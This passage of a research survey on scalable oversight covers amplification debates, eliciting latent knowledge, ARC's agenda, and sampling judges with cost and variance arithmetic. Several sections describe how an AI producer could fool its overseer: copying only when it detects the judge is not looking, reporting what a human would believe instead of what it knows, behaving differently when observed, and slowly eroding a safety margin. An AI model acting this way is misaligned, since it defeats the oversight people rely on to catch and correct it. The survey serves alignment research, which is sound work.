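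Developers could use larger teams as judges, which cost more to run, but this helps only if the judge needs a modest advantage over the producer. In Christiano's oracle model, a judge that sees only the output may need quadrillions of times as many queries as the producer, more than any realistic team could make. ALBA therefore depends on informed oversight, which would reduce the required advantage to one a team can provide.

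When Dai asked how much simpler C has to be than the judge, Christiano replied that the aim was for a team with a budget of kn to dominate one with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. With a constant k, the required relative advantage wouldn't grow as the models become more powerful.

Mistakes can carry over from one round to the next, because each model becomes part of the next judge. If every round had an independent 5% chance of letting a serious fault through, the chance of this happening at least once in ten rounds would be about 40%.

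### Weak early judges and sudden jumps

Dai worried about the first few rounds, when the model and the judge are both weak and even a moderately smart training process could fool the judge. Even a training process that isn't smart could eventually find every flaw in the judge by trial and error if it had far more computing power than the model.

Hubinger, who had suggested inspecting earlier versions of the producer, answered that the first rounds rely mainly on people, who would need tools good enough to understand simple models without help. Later rounds rely on training being slow and continuous, so that there would always be an earlier version of the model that, once amplified, could oversee the current one.

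Dai asked why one could assume that training will be gradual. Hubinger answered that it would be fairly surprising if future machine learning methods weren't. Dai was less sure, arguing that people sometimes improve things in leaps, so some algorithms must be able to do the same. For example, a future training algorithm might recognize where a series of small adjustments was heading and jump straight there.

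With the numbers above, a team built from one version can oversee any later version that is up to twice as strong. Progress can therefore be fast, as long as developers check the model before it has doubled in strength. If training speeds up, they can check more often. But if the model more than doubles in strength in a single step, more frequent checks don't help, and the developers can only discard the new version, if they notice the jump.

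Hubinger also argued that many natural attacks on a judge exploit knowledge that the judge lacks, so a fully informed judge would stop them. Dai replied that a convincing case would have to list every class of attack and show that the judge catches each one. Hubinger agreed, and hoped that the judge could learn to approve a model only if it can verify that the model is transparent to it. If the judge were unsure about a model, developers could retrain that model to be more transparent.

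Dai and Hubinger disagreed partly because they had different versions of the scheme in mind. In Hubinger's version, the new model mostly learns to imitate the team's answers. In the version Dai was criticizing, the team scores the new model's answers, which rewards the model for finding any answer that the team overrates. Dai thought the imitation version was considerably safer, and Hubinger was more skeptical of scoring than Christiano was.

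### Can a team follow every kind of reasoning?

A team with a large enough budget might still be unable to follow some reasoning that works. Christiano calls this an open question and tests it on a computation, C, which searches for a program that correctly answers many past questions and then uses that program on new ones. The program's beliefs deserve some trust because they come from a method with a good record, so the judge can't ignore them.

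The easiest case is a program that reasons from general rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". A team that can see the past questions can check how well the rules explain the answers. If the fit is good, the team has reason to believe the rules and can then repeat each deduction.

A harder case is a program that simulates a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a great deal of information about them, but only in terms of atoms. The team has to find out which patterns of atoms are Alice and Bob. It could try many translations from atoms to people and keep one that explains other facts it already knows about them. Christiano hopes that this search isn't much harder than finding the simulation in the first place.

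In Christiano's third example, which is deliberately alien, a program forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a square table of numbers, where each row and column corresponds to some fact about the world. Of all the tables that satisfy constraints set by the question and its context, the program picks the one with the largest determinant (a single number computed from the whole table) and reads the forecast off one corner. The rows aren't labeled with the facts they correspond to. If the forecasts keep coming true, the rest of the table probably contains other useful information, and a universal judge has to be able to extract it.

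Christiano thinks a careful Bayesian might manage this, because a correct reading of the table would explain both why the numbers satisfy the constraints and why the forecasts come true. Without that reading, the Bayesian would have to explain each separately. He describes this reasoning as speculative.

Christiano worries less about the fourth case, a program that designs another program. If the first program has good reasons to think that the second will work, a judge that is better informed than the first program will know those reasons too. Christiano is much more worried about opaque methods that "just work".

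Even if large teams could follow all of this reasoning, their members would still be vulnerable. Christiano expects that a person who has to deal with arbitrarily complex inputs will sometimes behave badly, so he would show each person only small, simple ones. But some of what people know is useful only when they can see a lot at once, such as a whole picture or a long argument. Restricting the inputs makes the team safer but may leave it less well informed than the producer.

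### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Christiano, later made translation the central problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions that look best. Those actions might protect the diamond, or they might replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video looks equally good in each case, but the predictor must have worked out what really happens to predict the video. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting the system to report what it knows.

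The obvious approach is to add a component that answers questions, called the reporter, and train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. The reporter could learn to answer in two ways. A direct translator puts what the predictor knows into human terms, while a human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Both get every training question right. If a clever plan later swaps the diamond for a fake, the direct translator reports the swap, but the human simulator says that the diamond is safe.

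Labeling mistakes in the training data make things worse. If people wrongly mark 2% of the answers, and the reporter can predict which ones, the human simulator can score 100% while the direct translator can score only 98%.

Christiano and colleagues then ask whether amplification would help, assuming it works as intended. People with AI assistants would still learn about the world by proposing and testing ideas that they can follow. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by making many small adjustments, is not limited to ideas that people can follow. For example, training a system to explain why a protein folds as it does could plausibly take far more resources than training a successor to AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. If so, training a team that knew as much as the predictor would take far more resources than training the predictor itself, and no modest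 k would be enough.

One response is to search directly for the picture of the world that would let people make the best predictions, instead of waiting for people to discover it. But that picture might not include anything people would recognize as a diamond. Someone would then have to work out which parts of it correspond to the diamond, which is the same translation problem Christiano met in the atom-by-atom simulation.

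Developers could also try to make training prefer the direct translator. Penalizing complexity could help, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. But the penalty may stop favoring the translator as the predictor grows, because the translator may have to become more complex while the human simulator stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues found a penalty on computing time more promising, because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, but they couldn't show that it would always be enough.

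In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some solution works in every case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### Where this research stands in 2026

The problem remains unsolved, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that one kind of solution can't be guaranteed to work. The paper defines an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. The proof covers training that uses only the system's behavior and has no preference among equally capable systems. If the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, such training may produce a system that imitates the evaluator instead of answering honestly, even if all the feedback during training was correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will imitate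 the evaluator.

For the case without training mistakes, the theorem shows only that an imitator is possible, not how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out training that favors honest systems for another reason, such as simplicity, or that uses information from inside the network. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world in the same terms, so they leave out the translation problem. They don't propose a solution.

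Other researchers look for latent knowledge in existing language models. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple probes recovered correct answers from a model's activations even when the model's output was wrong. Its own method trains a second persona inside the model to report on what the model knows, like the observer described earlier. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is. In deployment, developers would ask the model for the answer that an ideal evaluator would favor. This might work, but nobody can check the step from the best real evaluator to an ideal one, and the theorem allows failure at that step. Researchers at Anthropic make the related point that automated research is easier to check on alignment failures with public benchmarks than on eliciting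 latent knowledge.

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* says that ARC no longer pursues most of the approaches in the 2021 report. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent post by an ARC researcher, describes a plan to analyze a network's weights to estimate how often it would behave catastrophically, without waiting for examples, and then train the network to lower that estimate. So far, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network with typical random weights more efficiently than running the network on random inputs would.

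To estimate how a trained network will behave, ARC wants to watch its whole training and record each new structure as it forms. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals no more than running it would. A finished network might be equally unreadable, but someone who had watched it learn would have a record. Suppose the network learned that some compound makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer. The estimator would learn this at the same time, so a plan that relied on that fact would raise the estimate of catastrophe. ARC hopes this would produce an "epistemically competitive" overseer, roughly the practical version of a universal judge.

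Much of the plan is still missing. According to the post, ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate. ARC has also mostly set aside a related project to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, such as when a diamond looks safe only because someone hacked the camera. The post's author can't explain how this detection would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

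David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, became skeptical of ARC's plan while working there and explains why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. One objection is that some of what happens inside a network may have no explanation worth finding, and it is unclear how ARC should decide which parts to explain. A researcher who had since returned to ARC replied under one of the posts in the series that ARC's answers to most of these questions were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025 and easier to prove wrong, though perhaps not more comforting.

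## How can a judge spend far more on an output than the producer did?

Most remedies for the judge's ignorance make judging take more resources. A person with a team of model copies, or one who compares a story with a whole library, may spend many times the resources the producer did. Dai asked Christiano why this wouldn't make safe methods uncompetitive. Christiano replied that the judge needs to score only a small random sample of outputs, so it can spend a great deal of resources on each one while adding little to the total.

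### The cost per output

Let producing an output cost 1 unit and judging it cost k units, and let the judge score a randomly chosen fraction ε of all outputs. The average cost per output is then 1 + kε:

| Cost of judging one output (k) | Fraction judged (ε) | Average cost per output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | all | 11 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 2 |
| 1,000 | all | 1,001 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1/10,000 | 1.1 |

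Christiano's rule of thumb is that a judge using ten times the producer's resources should score fewer than a tenth of the producer's outputs. If it scored exactly a tenth, judging would use as many resources as producing, and the total would double. In *AI control on the cheap*, he suspects that society could cope if aligned AI cost 10% more or even twice as much, but he aims for no productivity loss. He also points out that a safe system only 10% as efficient as its unsafe rival could serve as the judge that trains an efficient one.

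The cost ratio k can be very large when the judge is a person. If someone who charges $100 an hour spends three hours on an output that cost a cent to generate, k is 30,000. Christiano's *Human in the counterfactual loop* describes a system that consults a person about, say, 0.001% of its decisions and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. A thousand machines that each make one decision a minute would make 1.44 million decisions a day. About 14 would go to the person, who could spend half an hour on each, although the machines had acted within seconds.

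### Why the incentive survives

Suppose the judge scores each output with probability ε, and the producer's reward is the judge's score B(y) if output y is scored and zero otherwise. The expected reward for y is then ε · B(y). Since ε is the same for every output, the output with the highest B(y) also has the highest expected reward, so the producer's best policy is the same as if the judge scored everything.

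Consider the disguised copy again. A cheap judge that costs 1 unit gives it 0.9 and gives an original story 0.6. A thorough judge that costs 1,000 units finds the source and gives the copy 0.1. Developers who can spend 1 unit per story on judging can use either the cheap judge on every story or the thorough judge on one in a thousand:

| | Average reward, copy | Average reward, original | Training favors |
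|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge, every story | 0.9 | 0.6 | Copying |
| Thorough judge, one story in 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | Original work |

The rewards in the second row are tiny, but dividing each score by ε restores them to 0.1 and 0.6.

This works only if the producer can't tell which outputs the judge will score. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also by Christiano, describes choosing them after the producer has acted, using a random draw that it can't predict. The judged outputs are then a random subset and can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a producer that behaves well on them must behave well on the others too. Developers who collect training examples beforehand have no such guarantee, because the examples may contain misleading patterns or go out of date.

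The guarantee concerns average behavior, so it is little comfort if a single unjudged output can do irreparable harm.

### What sampling loses

To see what sampling costs in learning, take the rescaled reward, which is B/ε when the judge scores the output and 0 when it doesn't. Its average is ε · (B/ε) = B, so it is an unbiased estimate of the judge's score. Its average square is ε · (B/ε)² = B²/ε, and subtracting the square of the average gives the variance:

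Variance = B² · (1/ε − 1)

An output worth 0.6 that the judge samples at a rate of one in 1,000 earns 600 once in a thousand times and 0 otherwise. The table shows how many outputs of this kind it takes to estimate the average reward with a standard error of 0.05:

| Fraction judged | Standard deviation of the reward | Outputs needed | Of which judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.8 | 1,300 | 130 |
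| 1/100 | 6.0 | 14,300 | 143 |
| 1/1,000 | 19 | 144,000 | 144 |
| 1/100,000 | 190 | 14.4 million | 144 |

The number of judged outputs hardly changes. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an output with zero reward has no effect on the system, so sampling amounts to training only on the judged outputs, with larger steps. Developers can reduce the noise by subtracting a typical score, such as 0.5, before dividing by the sampling rate ε. When one output in 1,000 is judged, this cuts the standard deviation from 19 to about 3. It leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, but it adds no information about unjudged outputs.

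The formula 1 + kε can therefore be misleading. Suppose a system has to learn entirely from the judge and needs a million scores, and k is 1,000. Scoring every output takes a million outputs and uses about a billion units. Scoring one in 1,000 takes a billion outputs and uses two billion units. Sampling reduces the total only if the system also learns from the outputs that the judge skips.

### Learning from unjudged outputs

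Christiano calls the general problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The system makes many attempts and sees its reward on only a few, but it has to do well on all of them. Unjudged attempts can still teach it how the world works, for example that dropping a box can break what is inside. The judge's scores then only have to teach it what people want. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" expects an objection to any plan that involves dropping them, without having seen many such plans rejected.

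On this view, the number of scores needed depends on how hard it is to learn what the user wants, beyond learning the task itself. If 10,000 scores are enough and each takes 1,000 times as much work as producing an output, judging takes as much work as producing 10 million outputs. That adds 10% to a training run of 100 million outputs, but only 0.1% to a run of 10 billion. Christiano calls this additive overhead, meaning extra work that doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task or the ability of the system.

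The argument assumes that a few scores are enough for a model to learn what the judge wants. Dai asked whether such training would be competitive with ordinary training, and a reader of Christiano's proposal doubted that a few scores would contain enough information. Whether they do probably depends on the task. A capable model already knows a great deal about people, so it might learn from a few scores that users dislike broken boxes. It is less likely to learn from so few every kind of borrowing that counts as plagiarism.

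A person consulted too rarely, such as once a century, may forget what to do. Christiano considers this a weak limit, because one person can stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from many machines.

The problem also changes if the producer can influence when it sees a reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies agents that can predict, and sometimes control, whether they will observe their rewards. Christiano's random draw rules out this kind of control.

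### A cheap stand-in for the judge

Developers can also train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the judge's score and use its predictions as rewards for all outputs. Reward models are standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare a limited number of responses and the reward model scores the rest.

The obvious danger is that the producer learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Christiano's remedy in *AI control on the cheap* keeps the incentive correct on average. Let S be the stand-in's score and B the judge's:

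1. The producer receives S for every output.
2. For a random fraction ε of outputs, the judge also works out B, and the producer receives an additional (B − S)/ε.

The average reward is S + ε · (B − S)/ε = B, however inaccurate the stand-in is. S can be as crude as the amount of money the system earned. A more accurate stand-in leaves the average unchanged but reduces the variance, which is now (B − S)² · (1/ε − 1). If the stand-in is off by 0.05 and ε is one in 1,000, the standard deviation is about 1.6 instead of 19.

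If disguised copies fool the stand-in, it gives each one 0.9. About once in a thousand copies, the judge finds the source and the producer receives an additional −800. The average reward is the correct 0.1, but training rewards copying until the first correction arrives.

Christiano suggests setting the sampling rate ε roughly equal to the stand-in's typical error. If both are δ, the variance is δ² · (1/δ − 1) = δ(1 − δ), which is never more than a quarter, so the result is no noisier than a reward that is always either 0 or 1. By this rule, judging one output in 1,000 requires a stand-in that is accurate to within 0.001, and few judges are that consistent with themselves. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same short story repeatedly, and its scores varied by 4 to 5 points out of 100. No stand-in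 can predict that variation, so under this rule such a judge would score about one output in 22. It could score fewer, but the reward would be noisier.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues work out the best rate for a related problem in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025). They want to estimate the average score that an expensive rater would give, and they combine it with a cheap rater using the same kind of correction. Let K be the expensive rater's cost divided by the cheap one's, V the variance of the expensive scores and D the average squared difference between the two raters. If D is small enough for the cheap rater to be worth using at all, the best fixed rate is

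ε = √( (1/K) · D / (V − D) )

With K = 1,000, V = 0.04 and D = 0.01, the expensive rater should score about 1.8% of outputs, or one in 55. This makes the squared error 72% lower than using the expensive rater alone on the same budget. Because the best rate falls only with the square root of the cost ratio, this plan spends about 18 times as much on expensive ratings as on cheap ones. Setting ε = 1/K keeps the cost per output low, but reaching the same accuracy costs more in total than it does at the best rate.

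Developers who leave out the correction get smoother rewards, but the stand-in's systematic errors remain. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows why more data doesn't help. If the errors in the reward average out to zero, and spending more on each score can't reduce the noise below some floor, the best plan is to buy many of the cheapest scores. But if the errors lean in one direction, as when a judge always overrates disguised copies, averaging over more attempts doesn't remove them.

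### Choosing which outputs to judge

A judge can use its effort better by concentrating on outputs where the stand-in is likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the best scoring rate for each output is proportional to the stand-in's typical error on outputs of that kind, up to a threshold beyond which the judge should score every one. Dividing each scored output's correction by that output's scoring rate keeps the average right.

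Suppose 90% of outputs are easy, with a typical error of 0.05, and 10% are hard, with a typical error of 0.5. If the judge scores 1% of all outputs at random, the corrections add a variance of about 2.7. If it instead scores 0.5% of the easy outputs and 5% of the hard ones, the variance falls to about 0.9 for about the same amount of work.

This assumes that somebody knows where the stand-in goes wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that automated raters' estimates of their own uncertainty are imperfect and that little information is available at the start. A stand-in that has never seen a certain disguise may confidently misjudge a copy, which then looks like an easy case. Their method requires every output to have some chance of reaching the judge, because otherwise a confidently wrong score would never be corrected.

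### Experiments with sparse judging

Several experiments from 2026 measured how far a small number of expensive scores can go. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on math problems and treated the correct answers as the expensive information. Where a model had no correct answer, its own most common answer among several attempts took its place. Their method, CARE, uses small classifiers to divide the problems into those where the common answer looks reliable, those where buying the correct answer would change the training most, and the rest, which it discards. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on six math tests:

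| Training signal | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Common answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Correct answers for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers for the 20% that CARE chose | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Correct answers for all problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

(The column names give the models' sizes in billions of parameters.)

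Correct answers for a random fifth of the problems did almost nothing, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the argument for random sampling, because the setup had no correction term. Wrong common answers stayed in the training data as if they were right, and the models trained on their own mistakes until their performance collapsed. When Wang and colleagues dropped the common answers and trained only on problems with correct ones, random selection and the other simple selection methods did better than before, so an uncorrected stand-in can be worse than none.

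*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses a committee of reward models, each of which picks its favorite among 20 candidate responses to a prompt. If the members mostly agree, the committee compares two of the responses itself, and if they are divided, an expensive judge does. The committee never trains on its own verdicts, because that would gradually corrupt it. On a 1.5B model, *AERO* beat three other methods given the same budget of up to 30,000 expensive comparisons. On a 1B model, its lead over the next-best method was smaller but consistent.

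But a committee of models with similar blind spots would agree that a disguised copy is excellent, so AERO would not send it to the judge.

Ye and Benton tested a setting closer to Christiano's, with an expert judge much more capable than the producer and a stand-in about as capable as the producer. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 of them. The researchers then asked how much of the resulting improvement a stand-in could recover with fewer:

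| How the stand-in learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback in its instructions | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer scores | Up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Further training on expert feedback | 80%, up to 20 times fewer; 100%, 3 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

When training used an unimproved stand-in, the expert's scores rose at first but fell within a few hundred steps, while the stand-in's scores kept rising. The damage was hard to undo, so the researchers kept checking with the expert and updating the stand-in. The stand-in held up much better when it learned from the expert's written comments than from scores alone, which can show that a story is weak but not what to look for in the next one.

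Unlike Wang and colleagues, Ye and Benton found no benefit from choosing informative examples. They chose only 5 to 10 examples from about 100 to put into the stand-in's instructions, and the results varied more between instructions written from the same examples than between ways of choosing the examples. The finding may therefore not carry over to larger samples.

The largest reported reduction in the number of choices needed for training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9B model while continuously updating its reward model, and used the reward model's uncertainty to decide which pairs of responses to ask about. A larger model simulated the people choosing between the responses. Fewer than 20,000 choices matched the performance of 200,000 under the usual approach, which collects all the choices before training.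 They project, by extrapolation, that a million choices would match a billion.

A stand-in can also be cheap to build. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small judge learned from 500 responses that GPT-4o had labeled, at a cost of about $2.43. It used 10.7 times less computing time than a larger judge that wrote out its verdicts, and the producer it trained scored 0.643, against 0.594 for the larger judge's. GPT-4o also gave those scores, so some of the advantage may come from the small judge having learned GPT-4o's preferences.

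All of these experiments treated the expensive judge's verdict (or the answer key) as the truth. They show that developers can often imitate a judge with a tenth of the scores or fewer, but they can't show whether the judge misses anything that the producer knows.

### How large an advantage can sampling buy?

Suppose a training run produces a billion outputs and developers are willing to double its cost. If judging an output costs k times as much as producing it, the judge can score a fraction ε = 1/k of the outputs. At 1,000 times the cost, it can score a million. At 50,000 times, it can score 20,000, about as many as Asghari and colleagues needed, though they were teaching general preferences rather than exposing hidden faults. Sampling can therefore plausibly let a judge spend thousands or tens of thousands of times as much per output as the producer did. That is more than enough if the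 judge can see how the producer worked, since it might then need only a modest advantage.

Longer tasks leave less room for a judge to outspend the producer. The judge described earlier needed 10,000 hours to search a finished program for security holes. If the producer spent an hour on each of a million programs, doubling the total cost would pay for 100 such searches. The same money would pay for a judge that could see the producer's work to spend an hour on every program.

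An exponential advantage, such as the one in Christiano's oracle model, is out of reach. Start with a k of 1,000 and a million judged outputs, and let k double with each bit added to the key:

| Bits added to the key | k | Outputs judged in a run of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | about 1 million | about 1,000 |
| 20 | about 1 billion | about 1 |
| 30 | about 1 trillion | Probably none |

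In the mildest case worked out earlier, k was about seven quadrillion, so doubling the compute for a run of a billion outputs would cover only about a seven-millionth of one judgment. A model trained to stand in for the judge can't help, because it has to learn from cheats the judge has exposed, and there wouldn't be any.

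## When does judging only a sample stop working?

Scoring a random sample of outputs can give the producer the right incentives on average, but training can use those incentives only if there are enough scores to learn from and no single output can do irreparable harm. The producer also must not be able to tell when the judge will score it, and the judge must catch the faults in the outputs it does score.

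### Enough scores to learn from

Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, doubted Christiano's hope that a system could learn what the judge wants from a few scores. If those scores don't contain enough information to narrow down the true reward, the approach would need something else even in principle.

Judging only a sample can fail when the cases that matter are rare. For example, the standards "the story is original" and "the story doesn't copy an English-language book" might disagree about only one output in 10,000. A judge who scores 1,000 random outputs would then have a 90% chance of seeing none on which the standards disagree. With 20,000 outputs, the chance is still 14%.

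But the disagreement may not stay rare. A producer that learned the looser standard would earn high rewards for copying foreign books, so training would push it to do so more often. A judge that was still scoring would soon see such copies, while scores collected before training would cover almost none.

This may partly explain why Asghari and colleagues needed so few choices when they updated their reward model throughout training. In their basic online method, the producer wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a simulated person chose between only two of them. They used the reward model's estimates to select further responses for training. When they tried to train the producer directly on the choices, without a reward model, the results weren't competitive. Much of the method's success therefore came from extrapolating from judged outputs to unjudged ones. But the choices came from another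 neural network, and a real person's preferences may be harder to learn.

Dai had a different doubt, which would remain even if the scores were sufficient. A producer may plan by considering many possible outputs and predicting the reward for each. It can predict a simple reward accurately with little computation. If the judge uses ten times the producer's resources, the producer would have to rely on a rough imitation of the judge, and each prediction would take up more of its capacity.

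For example, a producer that can use 1,000 units of computation per decision can compare 1,000 candidates if each prediction takes one unit, but only 20 if each takes 50. If the quality of the candidates follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is on average 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 20 only 1.9. Developers who used the simple reward would have the stronger system, at least as measured by that reward.

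The strength of Dai's objection depends on what the judge uses its resources for. A judge may need 1,000 units to find the source of a disguised copy, but the producer already knows that it copied, so it can predict the low score with almost no effort. The objection is stronger when the judge uses its resources on something the producer hasn't worked out either, such as the long-term effects of a plan.

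Dai also asked why Christiano wanted to use reinforcement learning, since a team of model copies that is good enough to judge might also be good enough to imitate. People usually prefer scoring to imitation when nobody can demonstrate the task, when scoring takes less effort than demonstrating, or when they want to surpass the demonstrator. Dai thought that none of these reasons applied. Christiano thought that giving up reinforcement learning might be far worse than a tenfold slowdown, depending on how well reinforcement learning works. Scoring certainly takes less effort for tasks like factoring, but those tasks don't need a judge that takes a lot of resources.

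### No single output that does irreparable harm

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources.

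The formal version compares the system with an aligned one over T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can matter, and let L be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can put a system trained on the latest data to use. The goal is a total shortfall of no more than a constant times

ρ · L · √T

The limit on the total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the limit per decision shrinks. If ρ is $10, L is 100 and the constant is 1, the limit is $1 million over a million decisions, or $1 each. Over 100 million decisions it is $10 million, or 10 cents each. If a single decision could do $1 billion of damage, the limit for a million decisions would be $100 trillion, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

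Christiano argues that continual retraining can achieve this goal if the scores are right. The total shortfall is the sum of what each decision loses, assuming the system is aligned from then on. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts as developers train it on the new cases. Mathematicians have proved limits on this kind of shortfall for training problems with a simple, bowl-shaped error curve. Neural networks don't fit that description, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly as long as an aligned system isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one.

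Judging one in 1,000 actions can be plenty or useless, depending on the stakes. Suppose an assistant manages a company's files, and developers need ten judged examples of a fault to train it away. The assistant will have taken about 10,000 faulty actions by the time the judge has scored ten of them, whether the fault occurs once in 100 actions or once in a million.

If the fault is a misfiled document that costs $2 to fix, the total damage is $20,000, or 2 cents per action at one fault per 100 actions. If the fault is permanently deleting all the company's records, which costs $100 million, the first occurrence may end the company. There is a 99.9% chance that the judge never scores that action, and even if it does, the records are already gone. Holding the sampled actions back until the judge approves them would prevent only one deletion in 1,000.

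When decisions vary widely in importance, Christiano suggests giving the important ones a larger share of the training and scaling their rewards down by the same factor, which keeps the average right. If one decision in 10,000 is high-stakes, a judge could score all of those and one in 1,000 of the rest with only about 10% more work than scoring one in 1,000 of them all. Shah objected that this is hard without knowing which decisions are high-stakes. For example, the assistant's deletion might look like routine cleaning. Shah wondered whether developers could notice very large rewards and sample similar cases more often afterwards, but couldn't yet see how. For decisions that are both very rare and very important, Christiano would also use simulations, though he doubted that anyone really knew how to handle such decisions.

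Some failures are too rare to show up in any practical sample. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 quantities are too large at once. If each is too large one time in 100, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are too large together is 10⁻⁴⁰. Billions of samples would almost certainly include no flagged action, but someone who understood the network's structure could calculate that probability.

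The calculation assumes that the 20 quantities are independent. A single unusual input that raised all of them together would make the catastrophe vastly more likely. In the experiments ARC had run when it published the proposal, its methods had not beaten sampling that concentrates on suspicious cases.

A low-stakes situation can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of tiny steps. An AI system could still cause enormous trouble there if people didn't understand the steps. For example, an agent that cut a safety margin by 0.1% a day would leave only 37% of it after 1,000 days, and a judge who examined any one of those days would see only a trivial change.

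One reader later commented that existing techniques had mostly solved the low-stakes problem. But Christiano's argument assumes that the scores are correct, and he thinks providing correct scores will probably require something like "knowing what the model knows". A single disguised copy does little harm, but a judge that can't recognize copies will keep rewarding them no matter how often developers retrain.

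### A producer that can't tell when the judge is looking

If the producer can tell which outputs the judge will score, it can do honest work on those and copy the rest. How much this earns depends on whether the unjudged outputs also receive a reward. The judge in the earlier examples gives a copy 0.1 and an original story 0.6, while the cheap stand-in gives them 0.9 and 0.6. With one output in 1,000 judged and the rewards corrected as before, the averages are:

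| What the producer does | Only judged outputs earn reward | Stand-in scores every output, judge corrects a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes original stories | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always copies | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Copies only when the judge isn't looking | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Without the stand-in, training rewards copying that the judge doesn't see as much as honest work, so the result depends on what the system already tends to do. With the stand-in, unseen copying gets the highest reward. The correction can't prevent this because it applies only to copying the judge sees.

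The producer can gain from copying even if it sometimes misidentifies which outputs are judged. Suppose it recognizes every unjudged output but mistakes a fraction m of the judged ones for unjudged. Its average reward is then about 0.9 − 0.8m, which is higher than the reward for honest work when m is below 37.5%. A producer that can only guess gains nothing, because it copies as often on judged outputs as on unjudged ones.

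*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) and *PRISM* (2026) both report that language models can behave differently when they think someone is observing them. The reason for the change isn't always strategic.

An AI system may be able to tell which of its outputs will be judged from the way developers collect the scores. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of an agent that sees its reward only in areas fitted with instruments. Such an agent could learn to behave well only near the instruments. Choosing the sample after the system has produced its outputs removes this clue only if developers also record every output in the same way. Recording an output usually takes much less work than judging it, so this adds little work overall.

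Judging would also have to continue after the system goes into use. If it stopped, a system that could recognize the change might start to behave differently. In one of the two failures of sampled oversight that Christiano considers most important, the system earns high rewards in training only as a means to some long-term goal of its own, and pursues that goal once circumstances change. In the other, the judge's evaluations aren't good enough.

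### Faults that the judge seldom catches

A judge that catches few faults could make up for it with harsher penalties. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that a punishment has to grow as it becomes less certain. The legal scholars Arlen and Kraakman discuss a modern version, in which a wrongdoer's liability equals the harm divided by the probability of detection. Saunders applied the idea to Christiano's problem in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*.

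In this scheme, the judge picks a hint at random and checks the output against only that hint. For plagiarism, the hint is a few books from the library. If the library has 100,000 books and the judge has time to check 100, it has a 0.1% chance of picking the one the producer copied. In Christiano's oracle model, the hint is a random key. For deception in general, it could be a random set of locations in a record of the producer's memory. The scheme requires that some possible hint would expose the fault, but nobody has to know which one.

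The calculation uses four quantities:

- g is the extra score that the producer gains from the fault.
- p is the probability that the judge catches the fault.
- f is the probability of a false alarm, in which the judge punishes honest work.
- P is the penalty.

A faulty output gains g but loses p · P on average, while an honest one loses f · P. Honest work therefore pays better if (p − f) · P is greater than g, which means

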